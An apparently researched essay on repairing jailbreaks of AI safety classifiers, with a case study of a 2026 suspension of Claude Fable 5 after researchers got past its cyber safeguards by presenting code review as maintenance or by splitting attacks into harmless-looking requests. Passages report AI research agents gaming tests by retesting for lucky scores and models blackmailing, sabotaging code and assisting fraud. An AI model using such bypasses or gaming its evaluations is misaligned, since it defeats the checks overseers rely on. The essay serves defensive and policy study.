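Some of the repairs probably also made the models worse at following instructions. Scores fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. All ten models still passed the check on general abilities, because its test of instruction following used only 200 prompts and could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A company that relied on such a check could release a model that was noticeably worse at ordinary work.

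Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a model closer to a product, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found a repair that used about 2,400 training examples. The repair closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The researchers didn't test whether such repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model under development usually still has to go through.

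Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also warns that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less in future, because models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That would make it harder to tell whether a fix had addressed the underlying cause.

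These views are compatible, because Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests could measure, while a deployed model is also used in situations that nobody has thought to test. A year after the blackmail findings, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more failures in leading models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, so removing the blackmail had evidently not fixed every related fault.

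A company might instead try to delete the dangerous knowledge from the model, so that a jailbreak can't extract it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined open models whose cybersecurity knowledge had been targeted by this kind of "unlearning". Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a new attack might recover it. Retraining the model can still be useful, but this is a good reason to repair the filter as well.

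### Testing the repair

Engineers can start by replaying the original attack through the whole system, including the software around the filter. If the attack fails, they know only that the system now blocks that particular attack.

Next, they need variants that weren't in the filter's training data. Changing only the forbidden question makes the test too easy, so some variants should also change the disguise, as in the rapid response study. People who had no part in the repair should write some of the variants, and they should be free to adjust each attack after it fails.

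Software can do part of this work. Anthropic aimed to build an automated attacker that would find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties that ran from April to September. A company can rerun such a system after every repair without recruiting anyone.

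### What 300 failed attacks can show

If engineers try 300 new variants of the attack and none gets through, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. With only 30 variants, the upper limit would be about 10%. Even a 1% success rate is high if attackers can keep trying, since 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

The rule holds only if the trials are independent. If a language model writes 300 rewordings of one prompt, most of them may succeed or fail together. Running ten prompts 30 times each through a trained classifier amounts to little more than ten trials, because the classifier gives each prompt nearly the same score every time. The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. If 300 role-play attacks fail, engineers have learned very little about attacks that use ciphers, or about an attacker who adapts.

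Engineers also have to count every result. One successful attack in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and engineers may be tempted to make a trivial change and test again with fresh attacks. A filter that lets through 1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of blocking all 300 in any one test, but a 22% chance of doing so at least once in five tests. Chen and colleagues caught their AI research agents cheating 39 times, and in 26 of those cases an agent had retested the same model to get a better score by chance.

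### Testing for new mistakes

A filter that blocked everything would pass all the tests so far, so engineers also need to test with harmless prompts that resemble the attack. Some should use the attack's disguise for an innocent request, such as a recipe in Morse code. Others should be plain questions on the same subject, such as a toxicology student's question about antidotes.

A filter that scores well on look-alikes may still block too many ordinary users. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a filter could reach Sangfor's F1 of 95 while blocking 5% of the harmless ones. That rate may be tolerable for borderline requests, but it would be 100 times the 0.05% that Anthropic's filter flagged on real traffic. Before the new filter goes live, the company can run a shadow deployment on its own traffic to measure how often the filter would block ordinary requests.

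The tests should also include old incidents. Software teams keep past faults as regression tests, which they run after every change to check that the faults haven't returned. For a filter, each test should include the original attack and some variants kept out of the training data, because otherwise it may only measure what the filter has memorised. For a repaired model, engineers need to run each test many times, since its answers to the same prompt can vary.

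Someone also has to update the expected verdicts when the policy changes. For example, when Anthropic relaxed its biology rules in August 2026, some questions that Fable 5 had correctly blocked in June became ones it should answer. If the expected verdicts are out of date, engineers might reject a good filter because it follows the new policy.

### When to remove the temporary block

Passing these tests is necessary before the emergency block comes off, but the tests contain only attacks that someone thought to include. Live traffic can supply the rest of the evidence:

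1. The company runs the repaired filter in shadow while the temporary block stays on.
2. Reviewers read exchanges that the block stops but the repaired filter would allow.
3. If these are harmless, engineers switch the block to recording only, first for a small share of traffic and then for all of it.
4. They delete the block after a period without harmful exchanges, and keep a copy that they can restore within minutes.

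When the block stops a prompt, the model never answers it, so the repaired filter has no answer to check. Engineers can have the model answer the blocked prompts in a closed test system, where no user sees the answers, and run the filter on them.

Suppose the temporary block stops 2,000 exchanges a week, and the repaired filter would stop only 40 of them. Reviewers read a random 300 of the other 1,960 and find nothing harmful. As many as 1% of the 1,960 could still be harmful, or about 20 a week. The company can probably accept that risk if the exchanges are crude jokes. If they concern nerve agents, reviewers should read all 1,960, which would take about 65 hours at two minutes each.

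A week without attacks is weak evidence that the repaired filter works if the attackers gave up when the block went on, because they may return when it comes off. Engineers should therefore keep attacking the filter themselves while they withdraw the block. How long they wait before withdrawing it should depend on how much harm a missed attack could do and how much harmless work the block is stopping. A pattern that matches one attacker's exact wording can stay for months because it stops little harmless work, while a block on all of biology is worth narrowing as soon as the repaired filter passes its tests on part of the subject.

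Sometimes no lasting fix works, and the company decides to keep the restriction. It should then write the restriction into the policy, so that users know about it and the next version of the classifier is trained on it. Otherwise old blocks pile up, each stopping a few harmless requests for reasons nobody remembers. If every temporary block has an owner and an expiry date from the start, someone has to justify keeping it.

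## The Claude Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it from all customers three days later. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass its cyber safeguards, and the US government had responded with an order that Anthropic could obey only by switching the model off. The order also covered Mythos 5, the less restricted version for trusted organisations.

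| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials about its researchers' finding |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | The department lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 with a new classifier |
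| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 with looser cyber rules |

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the first two days from unnamed sources on both sides. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and nobody had objected. Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies also raised concerns by the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

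The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Export controls usually restrict what a company sends abroad, but this order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export control powers against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

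Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 users lost access by about 10 p.m. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, but businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products had almost no time to switch. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for internal tools and automated agents that might still be calling Fable 5.

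### What the researchers had found

Anthropic showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. She describes the paper's experiment in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the work as ordinary maintenance. They turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. In one case, according to Anthropic, the model produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

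Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit demonstration reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) added that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

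This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's paper gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic later proposed a severity scale on which a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating.

It is much weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. A test that even Haiku 4.5 passes is too easy to show what a far stronger model would do with the same prompt. A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If the technique got Fable 5 to find those, the bypass would be serious even though Amazon's examples were not. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe such a test.

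### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls, hoping to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the bypass.

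Sacks argued that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public, so any way through them was serious. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar that Mythos had set. This is a reasonable answer to Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, because the government was worried about what someone else might get out of Fable 5, while Anthropic was judging what the researchers had got.

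It was also normal to expect a quick fix, since companies responding to an incident ordinarily limit the harm first and settle the cause later. Anthropic could probably have put a rough block on the reported technique within hours while it argued about severity. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

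But it isn't clear that Anthropic had a fair chance to do so. Ninety minutes is very little time to write and test even a rough filter. The Anthropic source also describes a demand to remove the models, with no mention of a fix. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute.

The order was also poorly matched to the finding, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, whom the order would have left free to use Fable 5. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that may explain the focus on foreigners. According to that report, the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that officials hadn't raised this suspicion when they discussed the Fable jailbreak.

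In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other departments had reviewed the order, and that Kessler said the law didn't require such a review for this type of letter. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

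### Anthropic's objections and the doubts about patching

Anthropic called the bypass narrow. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, and the company had warned at launch that smaller ones would turn up. It argued that recalling a model over each smaller jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases by any leading developer. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

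CNAS also describes such weaknesses as fundamental to machine learning, and concludes that the government needs a way to rate them. That supports Anthropic's general point but doesn't show that this bypass was minor. The case for calling it narrow also depends on how far anyone had tried to extend it.

Moussouris went further and wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". In her view, the prompts worked because they were the requests defenders make every day, so any filter that stops them also stops people from repairing their own software. A group of security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, though Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the paper. Although Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (extract reproduced in Willison, 2026), Anthropic chose who saw the paper.

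Amy Herzog, security chief at Amazon Web Services, wrote in the company's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the safeguards' most important purpose is to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". Searching code for flaws is part of both that research and routine defence. Whether blocking the research should count for more than allowing the defence is a policy decision, so training a classifier further can't settle it.

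### What the new classifier did

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's paper. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Opus 4.8 handles blocked requests instead.

Opus 4.8 is also one of the models that reproduced Amazon's results, so the new classifier does little to keep anyone from getting them. It is useful mainly if the same technique could have gotten something more dangerous from Fable 5, which the government feared and Anthropic denied.

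The 99% figure applies to "the specific technique" in the report. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts, or say whether they included rewordings by people who had no part in building the classifier. Even at a 1% failure rate, an attacker who can keep trying could get through.

CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree both are "extraordinarily strong". This is some reassurance about Fable 5 as a whole, but Anthropic gives no figures from the tests, and a verdict that covers both versions can't show how much the new classifier added. If the earlier safeguards were already that strong, the June emergency is harder to understand, although safeguards that are strong overall can still have one serious weakness. Amazon's red team helped improve the protections, and Herzog endorsed the result. Amazon is a major investor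 in Anthropic and sells access to Fable 5, so it also had reasons to want the model back.

The change also caused more false positives in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but didn't publish a rate. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days users complained about restricted coding tasks and blocked biology questions. The biology complaints probably had another cause, since Fable 5 had blocked nearly all biology from the start. Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the organisations most in need of help would suffer most, because few of them would ever qualify for Mythos.

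The classifier was only part of what ended the suspension. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, in which Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 and noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on release standards. The new classifier was built for Fable 5, so it can't have been the reason for that decision. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve Fable 5's return.

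According to DW, Lutnick's letter lifting the remaining controls also cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. It also set up a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. As soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, it will start putting temporary measures in place. Anthropic's assessment is that Amazon's finding would not have qualified as one of the most severe.

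### Loosening the rules in September

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Interventions also fall when the company decides to allow something it used to block, so this isn't the same as 60% fewer mistakes.

Anthropic had changed its rule to let anyone use Fable to look for flaws in source code, as they already could with Opus 5. The classifiers also became more accurate. In Anthropic's tests on real traffic, they blocked significantly less work that the rules had always allowed, such as repairing known flaws and responding to break-ins. Anthropic hasn't published how much of the 60% came from each change. It had also widened the safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, a change that would have increased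 the number of blocks.

One of the outside tests of Fable 5.1 closely resembled Amazon's experiment. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 24 pieces of code, each with a known flaw. The attacker got the model to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but never a working exploit. Anthropic responded that its policy now permits this, although a similar result had contributed to the suspension of Fable 5 for all users in June.

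Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted repair work. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those ended in a working exploit, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. The results support part of Moussouris's argument, since a filter that blocked every such request would also block a lot of ordinary programming. They also support Anthropic's view that it is hard to get a complete attack out of Fable.

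Loosening the rules doesn't seem to have made serious attacks easier. Anthropic has an automated attacker that makes up to 400 calls to the model, learns which ones the safeguards block, and can go back and try another approach. Its goals include encrypting a victim's files and stealing data. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 did.

### A lasting fix or a temporary block

The June classifier looks more like a broad temporary block than a lasting fix. Anthropic published a success rate for only one technique and acknowledged that the classifier disrupted harmless users more than before. Two months later, it decided that much of the behaviour at issue was acceptable. The new rule on source code was the more lasting fix because it settled what was acceptable, whereas the classifier had blocked with a wide margin of caution.

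Some of the June work may have lasted, since Anthropic hasn't said that it removed the classifier and Fable 5.1 still blocks requests to write exploits. The block helped restore access to the model after about two and a half weeks, which may have justified some extra false positives. Anthropic said in June that it would keep refining the classifier but didn't set a date or a target for reducing the disruption.

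### Facts that remain private

Amazon hasn't published its paper, and the government hasn't published the evaluation that Kessler described. On 18 June, four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick asking for the technical evidence. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem before the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler testified a month later but didn't settle these questions, and declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

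The public also doesn't know what the other five companies told officials, or whether there was good evidence of Chinese access to Mythos. Anthropic hasn't said whether anyone besides Amazon's researchers used the technique. It was keeping Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have searched them, but it didn't mention a search in either of its June statements.

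If Anthropic is right that weaker models can do everything in the paper, Amazon could publish a redacted version at little risk. Outside researchers could then try the technique on harder targets.
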